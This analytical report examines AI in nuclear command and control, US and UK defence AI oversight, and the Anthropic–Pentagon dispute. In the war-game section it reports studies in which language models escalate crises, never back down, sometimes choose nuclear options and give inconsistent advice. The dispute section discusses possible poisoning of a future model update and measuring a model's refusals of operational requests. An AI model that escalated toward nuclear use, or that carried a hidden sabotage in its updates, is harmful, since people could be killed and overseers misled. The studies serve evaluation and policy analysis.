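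A more substantial disagreement is about which governments would accept dangerous automation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect it mainly from countries that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (their second-strike capability). A government that fears losing its weapons in the first few minutes may accept more accidents in return for speed, while one that feels secure gains little from a faster but less reliable system. US and Russian choices fit this pattern to some extent. The head of the US Air Force's nuclear forces said in 2016 that he wanted people aboard the new B-21 bomber. Russia has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, although outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment. Two countries are too few to confirm a general rule, especially as they differ in many other ways.

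In his 2026 article, Horowitz adds that the danger may change over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first. After accidents or disappointments, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations move closer to its real performance. AI could therefore make nuclear accidents more likely in the first period and less likely in the last. In the middle period, officers might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. This pattern could reconcile optimistic and pessimistic assessments, but Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim. A general pattern also does not show which stage a particular air force has reached.

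The AI Frontiers commentary argues that no leader would hand over a nuclear decision to AI, because elected leaders would face public outrage and authoritarian ones are even less willing to share power. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Horowitz, by contrast, argues that autocrats may welcome machines that cannot disobey, because they often distrust their own soldiers. The two arguments concern different people in the chain of command. An autocrat could keep the launch decision for himself and still replace the officers who carry it out with machines.

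The commentary also expresses confidence that leaders would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. Lin and Shanahan are more worried about how leaders form that judgment. If AI has already selected the satellite images, estimated the enemy's intentions and drafted the options, a leader may follow the machine without realising it. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is some evidence that China is not trying to automate such decisions, though a secret project might not appear in published requests. The study provides little evidence about indirect influence, since a tool for analysing satellite images would not count as nuclear.

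According to the commentary, AI is already making war more likely in three other ways. Governments are racing to develop it because they believe that falling behind would be disastrous, and the race makes them feel less secure. AI also contributes to miscalculation, because it can produce convincing fakes and because a rival's software capabilities are much harder to estimate than the number of its ships. Finally, it helps guide hypersonic weapons, which leave leaders less time to respond. The commentary therefore recommends prioritizing limits on these weapons over declarations about AI and launch authority. That is reasonable if delegating launch decisions to AI is as unlikely as the commentary claims, but limits on missiles would not prevent badly designed warning software from raising a false alarm.

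Analysts also disagree about whether AI could find the weapons a country would need to retaliate. Shanahan and Lin warn that better tracking of submarines could weaken a country's confidence in its deterrent, and Shanahan has the same concern about mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts that tracking would be enough for a successful attack. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could by then be anywhere within about 13 kilometres, an area of roughly 560 square kilometres. An attacker would need to track every launcher continuously and redirect all the missiles in flight at the same time. Small underwater drones that might track submarines have limited power and poor communications. These are good reasons to doubt that such an attack would work soon, but a government that believed its weapons were vulnerable might still put them on higher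 alert.

Many of these disputes stem from a disagreement about why the Cold War didn't lead to an accidental nuclear war. Horowitz notes that people who mainly credit luck will see any added complexity as dangerous, while those who credit careful planning and training will expect the same methods to work for AI. The historical record can't settle this disagreement, because both explanations are consistent with the absence of war.

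### War games with language models

Researchers have tried to get more direct evidence by asking language models to make decisions in simulated crises. In an influential early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old.

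Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely inspired by the Cold War. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn a model did the following:

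1. It assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only verbal descriptions of them, with no numbers to show which were more severe. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced was told.

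No model ever gave in or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Deadlines strongly affected who won. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 per cent of those with a deadline. These rates come from very few games. Claude's overall record of eight wins in 12 implies that it won six of six without a deadline and two of six with one.

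The figure that attracted most attention was 95 per cent, which the AI Frontiers commentary describes as how often the models "reached for the nuclear trigger". Readers could easily mistake this for the rate of all-out strategic nuclear attacks, which Payne reports were rare. Twenty out of 21 games is also about 95 per cent, so the figure may be the share of games in which a model took some lesser nuclear action, rather than the share of decisions.

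The much larger study by Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, produced far lower numbers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country that the model advised to create 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt five times on each of eight models. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

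The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM). Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and mentioning a nuclear strike.

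The two studies do not contradict each other. Payne's models could lose to an opponent and had repeated opportunities to escalate over many turns. Jensen and colleagues asked models for one recommendation from a short list and did not simulate what happened next. A model that rarely recommends nuclear use in a single answer could still choose it after 15 turns of mutual threats.

Neither result shows how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. The AI Frontiers commentary objects that no government would put a model in the position of Payne's simulated leaders. This is a strong objection to treating the 95 per cent figure as a forecast, but a weaker one to Payne's broader aim of understanding how models reason about a crisis, since defence ministries are already exploring AI for analysis and planning. Payne considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.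 Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a separate US–China war game without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive.

The inconsistency of the answers may be the most useful finding for someone assessing a planning tool. All five answers to the same escalation prompt matched in only 43 per cent of cases, although the researchers also shuffled the order of the options each time. An officer who asked only once might not suspect that asking again could produce a different recommendation. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't measure whether a model's advice is good. To estimate the danger, researchers would also have to test whether such advice changes what experienced officers recommend.

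### The US–China statement on human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire describe how this came about. In 2021, a US national commission on AI recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls that when he suggested a public commitment that year, Pentagon officials found the idea odd. The US government nevertheless included one in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and Britain and France made similar commitments. American officials then spent about two years seeking a matching statement from China.

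The American commitment is broader than the joint one because the United States promises to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president on starting or ending nuclear use. The Chinese account of the meeting refers to "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A fully automated warning system could therefore be compatible with the joint statement if a person gave the final order. Lin argues that even the American wording is ambiguous because it does not specify which parts of early warning need a person or what that person must be able to do.

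McGuire defends the narrow scope. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to improve early warning and detection. Whether he is right depends largely on what governments do with the time and trust that better warning creates, which the statement leaves to each of them.

Vaddi considers the statement evidence of shared intent rather than an agreement. The AI Frontiers commentary describes it as an easy concession, since neither leader would have handed the decision to a machine. The statement is also practically impossible to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it runs. Lin expects that a government could easily disguise the code's purpose, and he concludes that countries should focus on limiting their own risky uses.

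Since then, the United States has put a version of the principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence policy act for the 2025 fiscal year states that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. US Strategic Command repeated the human-in-the-loop commitment in March 2025 and also announced that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". By August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised human control in some form. The exceptions were Israel and North Korea.

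Horowitz proposes going further with an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which helped the US and Soviet navies avoid misunderstandings. Governments would share information about these systems and notify each other of accidents. This could help address the problem in Payne's game, where only one side knew that an escalation was accidental. A government would still have to persuade its rival that the escalation really was accidental. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

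## How the US and UK defence ministries assess their own AI

An assessor of nuclear command and control can concentrate on one use of AI, but a defence ministry has to assess hundreds. *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published for Congress in October 2026, reports that Pentagon officials counted 378 AI use cases in February of that year. A use case is a specific situation in which part of the department uses AI. The American and British ministries both set general principles centrally and leave each service or agency to apply them. Their procedures are therefore flexible enough to cover both a maintenance tool and a weapon, but two offices can follow the same guidance and reach different conclusions.

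### How the two countries adopted their principles

The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a CSET comparison of US allies, found that no country besides the US had yet adopted ethical principles for AI in defence. It described French and Australian views as "articulated", British and Canadian views as "emerging", and German and Dutch views as "nascent". These labels reflected how much each government had published, so a country with a careful but secret procedure could rank low.

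The allies agreed that military AI must comply with existing law, that people remain responsible for decisions, and that developers should look for ethical risks during design. They differed mainly in which ideas they borrowed from civilian AI policy. Stanley-Lockman warned that such differences could cause trouble in a coalition, because allies might field systems under different legal authorisations or think their partners were not sharing the risks equally.

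Britain adopted its own five principles in 2022 and more detailed rules in 2024. Unlike Britain, the United States has a separate policy for autonomous weapons that determines which systems its most senior officials must review.

### The American principles, tenets and toolkit

The five US principles are that military AI should be:

- Responsible: people use judgment and care, and remain answerable for what the system does.
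- Equitable: developers take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand the technology and can audit its data, design and documentation.
- Reliable: the system has a well-defined use, and testers check throughout its life that it is safe, secure and effective for that use.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

A programme manager could accept all five principles and still not know how to apply them. In May 2021, the deputy secretary of defense set out six Responsible AI tenets to put the principles into practice. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, the product and acquisition life cycle, the validation of requirements, cooperation with allies and other partners, and the workforce. Under these tenets, for example, officials should write responsible AI into a system's requirements, and should test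 the system and monitor it in use so that troops can trust it.

The tenets are weaker than a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, although the department has signalled that its staff should implement them.

A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 pieces of work ("lines of effort"). The Chief Digital and AI Office writes guidance, while the department's services and agencies ("components") do most of the work and find their own staff for it. The office also runs policy "sandboxes", in which officials compare AI use cases with existing policy to find gaps, risks and safety problems.

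In 2023 the office released a voluntary Responsible AI toolkit. A team using it identifies the ethical and safety issues relevant to its project, turns them into concrete requirements or tests, improves the system, evaluates the result, records its decisions and monitors the system in use. But according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the audit, the Marine Corps told the auditors that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A team working on a secret targeting model could therefore be unable to use the toolkit where its data are held.

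### Senior reviews for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, is binding. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen.

In the US, an autonomous weapon generally needs two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before troops receive it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers consider whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment"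 over the use of force, whether the weapon will stay within the area and time that the commander intends, and how its designers have limited the consequences of a failure. Lawyers also review the weapon, and testers have to show that it works in realistic conditions.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these senior reviews, and neither do some defensive weapons that work under human supervision, such as a ship's guns for shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Software that recommends targets to an analyst is outside the requirement too, because a person makes the choice. The requirement therefore depends on who selects the target, not on how many people a mistake could kill. The software stays outside it whether the analyst checks each recommendation carefully or accepts 99 per cent of them.

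The boundary is unclear. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. One difficult case would be a weapon that an officer sends to attack any tank within a ten-kilometre square. The officer has chosen a type of target and a place, but may not know whether any tanks are there.

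President Trump signed a memorandum in early June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Officials were still revising the directive in September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which cites the Washington Post. The 2023 text therefore appears to remain in force.

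Two developments suggest that the new version could be looser. Adevărul reports that at UN talks in Geneva that month, American and Russian diplomats got several provisions removed from a draft agreement, including one that required a person to verify targets identified by AI before an attack. In April, the US military also revised its targeting doctrine, which now envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that selects and attacks targets while a person only monitors it is autonomous, even if that person can stop it. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

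Congress may set its own limits. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

### The January 2026 strategy and the risk of delay

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, issued an AI strategy intended to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force. It sets new timelines for AI development and calls for measuring how new AI affects missions. It also changes the definition of Responsible AI to include using models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military uses, a central demand in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Chief Digital and AI Office must align existing guidance with the strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

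In a speech that month, Hegseth called approval cycles of months and years unacceptable and argued that the danger of moving too slowly would "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. This goes further than the OECD's advice to weigh the risks of using AI against those of doing without it, because Hegseth decided which risk was larger before anyone had assessed a particular system.

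Delay can lead to deaths. Suppose a base loses one person a month to drones that a new defensive system would stop. Three more months of testing would mean three more deaths. If the system has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fault that would kill 20 people, and the tests would find it, testing would save four lives on average and be worth the wait. If the chance were 10 per cent, testing would save only two lives on average, and the base should use the system immediately. The official has to estimate this chance before the tests, when there is little evidence to base it on.

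Hegseth turned the same idea into a procedure in a memo on defences against drones, which he signed on 28 September 2026. It covers the use of counter-drone systems in general, with or without AI. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main provisions:

- Commanders weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.
- An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force on counter-drone systems.
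- If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies Hegseth's office.
- Officials reuse other agencies' approvals and test results.
- They give interim or conditional approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

The department added in its press release that the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety (reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

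These provisions could save a second service from repeating an identical safety test that would teach it little. But they also make refusing harder than approving, because an official who is unsure has to defend a refusal to superiors within weeks, while the consequences of a mistaken approval may appear much later or in another unit. Reusing tests is also riskier for AI than for a gun, because models are brittle. Services can repeat a safety review after a material change that creates new risk, but only if someone recognises that the change is material.

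The Pentagon's 2022 plan presents Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because troops will use a system sooner if they trust it. Owen Daniels of CSET makes a similar point in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), where he treats responsible AI and operationally effective AI as the same thing. This argument is persuasive when testing reveals that a model doesn't work, since soldiers would soon stop using it anyway, but less so when a tool works well for its users and harms someone else.

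### What the congressional audit found

The GAO began its audit in September 2024, after a Senate committee asked it to review how the Pentagon was carrying out its responsible AI guidance. Between June and August 2025, the auditors surveyed ten components and asked each about a single use case. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works on weapons of mass destruction. The use cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

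| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets | 4 had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps to set them up |

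An assessment should identify risks, so the six components in the first row that found risks may have looked more carefully than the four that found none. The four with no matching requirements are more worrying. A supplier builds and tests a system to meet its requirements, so a tenet that never becomes a requirement may have no effect on the product. Some of the projects were at an early stage, however, and their teams may have added requirements later.

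The totals don't show whether the four cases without matching requirements were the same four in which nobody had identified a risk. If they were, the teams might have thought their tools harmless, which might be acceptable for office software. If all four were instead among the six with known risks, the teams would have found dangers and still not written the tenets into their requirements, which would be a serious failure for a weapon.

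The auditors also checked the department's central work and found that 29 of the 64 lines of effort, about 45 per cent, were unfinished as of April 2026. This measure is rough because it counts every effort equally. Naming a Responsible AI lead in each component, one of the first tasks officials completed, is much easier than changing how the department writes requirements.

By February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts, or one person for every 126 reported use cases, although it mainly supports the components and does not review every case itself. Officials expected the vacancies to remain while their office was reorganised. In August 2025, the department had placed the Chief Digital and AI Office under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering. Its chief had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary.

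### What ten cases can show

Ten cases are less than 3 per cent of the 378 that components had reported, and officials told the auditors that the true total was probably higher. Even a random sample of ten would give a very imprecise estimate. If 4 of 10 randomly chosen cases had no matching requirements, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 74 per cent of all cases, or roughly 46 to 279 of the 378.

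EconoTimes reports GAO's warning that the results cannot show how common the problems are across the department. Each component supplied only one case, however many it had. Officials answered questions about their own projects, so they had some reason to present them favourably. The finding that three of them didn't know about future monitoring is credible partly because it reflected poorly on them.

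The components answered the survey at least four months before Hegseth issued the January strategy, with its new emphasis on speed. The results therefore can't show whether the strategy has made assessments better or worse, but they could serve as a baseline if the auditors asked the same components the same questions again.

The survey can still show that a problem exists, since a single project without requirements based on the tenets disproves a claim that every project has them. But the audit measured whether components followed a procedure, not how dangerous their systems were. A team could satisfy all six tenets on paper with an inaccurate model, or build an excellent model without documenting its work.

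### When components interpret guidance differently

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council lets components compare their interpretations of the guidance. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials prioritized other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. It has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter defining its duties or how often it meets. Without a charter, the council could stop meeting again, leaving the department unable to quickly resolve problems such as inconsistent interpretations of the guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

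Four components told the auditors that during the gap they had problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty obtaining other components' practices while it built its own governance structure. It also complained that suppliers were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. A component in this position has to decide for itself how much a team must know about a model to call it "traceable". One might accept the supplier's test results, while another might demand access to the training data.

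Monitoring is also open to interpretation. Two services could both promise to monitor a model's outputs and report that they do, even if one compares 200 outputs with the correct answers every week and the other asks users once a year whether they are satisfied. Only the first is likely to notice a gradual fall in accuracy before it affects many missions.

Some variation is desirable, since a parts-ordering tool needs less supervision than a targeting tool. Variation is a problem when the owners of similar tools treat them differently because they interpret the same sentence in different ways. A council that met regularly could identify such cases. Six of the ten components said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets.

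The department agreed by email with the auditors' two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. KJZZ reports that the department had done neither by 22 October, eight days after the audit appeared. That is too soon to judge, but the record on earlier recommendations is a reason for caution. The Pentagon has yet to finish identifying its AI workforce, and GAO still lists as open an earlier recommendation to set a timeline for that work. The auditors have now suggested that Congress order the department to set that timeline and to define who is responsible for what in its AI work, which they had also recommended.

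### The British procedure under JSP 936

Britain's five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence*, with more detailed directions for applying them. Each of the ministry's 17 component organisations, including the Army, the nuclear weapons establishment AWE and a steel company, has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer.

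*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence's public summary of these officers' work, explains that they make sure their organisation has the processes, training and escalation routes to address the five principles. They do not develop, test or certify AI, so they do not decide whether a system is safe. The people closest to a project manage most of its risks, as they would with any other equipment. Senior responsible owners, the officials accountable for individual projects, pass more significant risks to more senior officials. The level of approval therefore depends heavily on how serious the local team thinks a risk is, and more senior officials may never hear of a danger that the team underestimates.

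Each senior officer submits a yearly statement, with auditable evidence, on how the organisation complies with the policy. The ministry uses "assurance" to mean collecting evidence and arranging it into a logical argument, so that decision-makers know how much confidence to place in a system. For a target-recognition tool, the argument might be that the model is accurate enough in the expected terrain, that operators can recognise its typical mistakes, and that they have time to check. If tests supported only the claim about accuracy, decision-makers could see that the other two lacked evidence.

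The ministry also treats delay as a risk. It warns that without proper assurance it could use systems too soon, while they are unsafe, or too late, after missing valuable opportunities. Unlike Hegseth, it does not say which mistake is generally worse. The British Army similarly wants careful planning without excessive bureaucracy.

An AI Ethics Advisory Panel that includes outside critics has met ten times since 2021 to advise and challenge the ministry. It helped write the principles and has reviewed draft policy and real cases.

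British organisations can interpret the rules differently too. Some adapt the central assurance framework to their own operations, and a minority reported not yet using AI. The ministry welcomes this flexibility and concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. It based this conclusion on the organisations' own statements and wrote the summary itself, so the summary is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be. The ministry acknowledges that its work is at a "formative stage" and that gaps remain in skills, data management and governance.

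The public summary describes in general terms how well organisations have set up their procedures, and expressly excludes the wider effects of adopting AI. It reports that over half of the organisations have introduced ethics guidance and training, but gives no error rates for British targeting tools.

### One target-recognition tool in both procedures

Suppose both countries consider the same software, which labels vehicles in drone images. An analyst confirms each label and a commander decides whether to attack. In tests, the model recognises 90 per cent of enemy vehicles on open ground and 60 per cent of those under netting. A front-line unit wants the software within a month, but retraining the model to handle netting would take six months.

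| Stage | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The component applies the principles and tenets | The team applies the five principles and JSP 936, perhaps with its organisation's own version of the assurance framework |
| Review by the most senior officials | Directive 3000.09 does not require one, because a person selects each target | Depends on whether the project's managers escalate a risk |
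| Treatment of delay | The January strategy favours speed | Acting too soon and acting too late are both risks |
| Later checks | Monitoring, if the component has planned it | Local risk management and a yearly statement for the whole organisation |

The first possible disagreement is about how accurate the model must be. If a fifth of enemy vehicles are under netting, the model will recognise 84 per cent overall. It would pass a requirement of 80 per cent overall but fail one of 70 per cent in every condition. American components and British organisations could each choose either requirement, so two offices in the same country might disagree even if the ministries did not.

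The one-month deadline makes the two countries more likely to reach different decisions. An American official following the January strategy would have a strong reason to approve the tool now and improve it in use. A British team could reach the same decision, but its assurance argument would have to address the tool's weak result under netting. The team might limit the tool to open ground or ask a more senior official to accept the risk. Neither decision is obviously right. If the unit would otherwise miss many launchers, even a flawed tool could save lives, but analysts might also assume that a wood is empty because the tool found nothing there.

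The positions could reverse if engineers connected the software to a drone that attacked without waiting for the analyst. Directive 3000.09 would then normally require approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before development and again before use. In Britain, the project's managers would have to recognise the change as a significant new risk and escalate it. They would very likely do so for such an obvious change, but this is less certain if the analyst stayed and had less time to object.

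A supplier's conditions could also determine whether a ministry accepts an AI tool. Suppose the contract allowed the model to identify vehicles but not people. Under the January strategy, US officials would count this restriction against the tool if they thought it limited lawful uses, however well the model performed. None of the five British principles concerns a supplier's restrictions, so a British team that needed to find only vehicles could accept the condition.

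The enemy might then put half of its vehicles under netting, which would reduce the model's overall accuracy from 84 to 75 per cent. An American component could notice the drop within weeks if it checked outputs against correct answers, but might not if it had made no plans for monitoring. In Britain, the yearly statement would probably come too late and would cover the organisation's procedures, so the unit using the tool would have to give the warning. Analysts would have to report vehicles that the model had missed, which they could do only if someone was still looking at the images without its help.

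## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude language models, considered Claude unsafe for two military uses and refused to let the Pentagon use it for them. The Pentagon assessed the same product and concluded that the company was a risk to national security. The dispute over Anthropic's conditions led to two lawsuits in 2026, which made much of both sides' reasoning public.

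### From the contract to the designation

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the main dates of the dispute.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks to use Claude "for all lawful uses"; Anthropic drops most of its restrictions but keeps two |
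| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth's AI strategy requires an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 27 February | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that the company is a "supply-chain risk" |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
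| 9 March | Anthropic sues |

The two remaining restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, were already in force when the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. The existing terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The restrictions were purely contractual, since Anthropic can't see what the department asks Claude and has no technical means of enforcing them.

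At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat would imply that Anthropic endangered national security, and the second that the company was essential to it. His announcement three days later also barred every company that works with the US military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government has since conceded that no statute allowed this.

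### Anthropic's concern: reliability and misuse

In emails in the court record, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limits to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The risk of such mistakes grows when a model acts with little supervision. In public, Amodei attributed the problem to "today's technology", so a more reliable model could remove this objection.

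The objection to surveillance was partly that Claude might malfunction and collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The second concern was that Claude might do exactly what its user wanted, because Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an analyst might lawfully look up one person's public records, but software could combine the records of millions of people. A more accurate model would make this second problem worse.

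Anthropic's position was also partly moral. It said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", a claim that no test of Claude could confirm or refute.

### The Pentagon's concern: dependence on a supplier

Michael wrote the department's risk analysis, a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. He argued that the risk grew during the negotiations. According to the memo, Anthropic first insisted on limits stricter than the law, then asked for a role in approving operations, and later became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of Claude during active operations. Michael also feared that the company could disable or alter the model during a war.

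The claim about approving operations shows how differently the two sides could see the same proposal. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a commander with minutes to act would see that the company might refuse the request.

Michael gave a shorter version on CNBC on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which many defence contractors do (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). These restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record, so he may have been describing other terms. Thayer (2026) defends the department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute,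 a think tank. He argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

The department does depend on Anthropic's products. It gave its offices 180 days to remove them, and a force that needs months to replace a tool can't do so during a battle. But relying on any sole supplier carries this risk, since the supplier could also go bankrupt or suffer an outage. A second supplier would reduce the risk. If each had a 2 per cent chance of being unavailable in a crisis, and the causes were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.04 per cent.

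The department could also measure how often Claude refuses a request. If testers made 3,000 realistic requests without a refusal, they could rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an operation that made 200 requests would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one refusal. Such a test could not show whether Anthropic would withhold a future model or end its contract.

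### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute before her defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin concluded that the statute concerns covert acts and does not apply to openly insisting on contract terms.

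She also found serious faults in the risk assessment. Regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to prepare it, but Michael prepared it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The record contained no discussion of less drastic measures. His fear that Anthropic would interfere during an operation had no technical basis, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future update. But the department and its cloud providers test every new model before using it, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss the problem. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael was still telling Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

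The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. This designation rested on a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", and the majority did not require hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority found that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no later access to the model. It also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, whereas Lin had attributed it to the company's speech. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this statute, like the first, required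 malicious intent.

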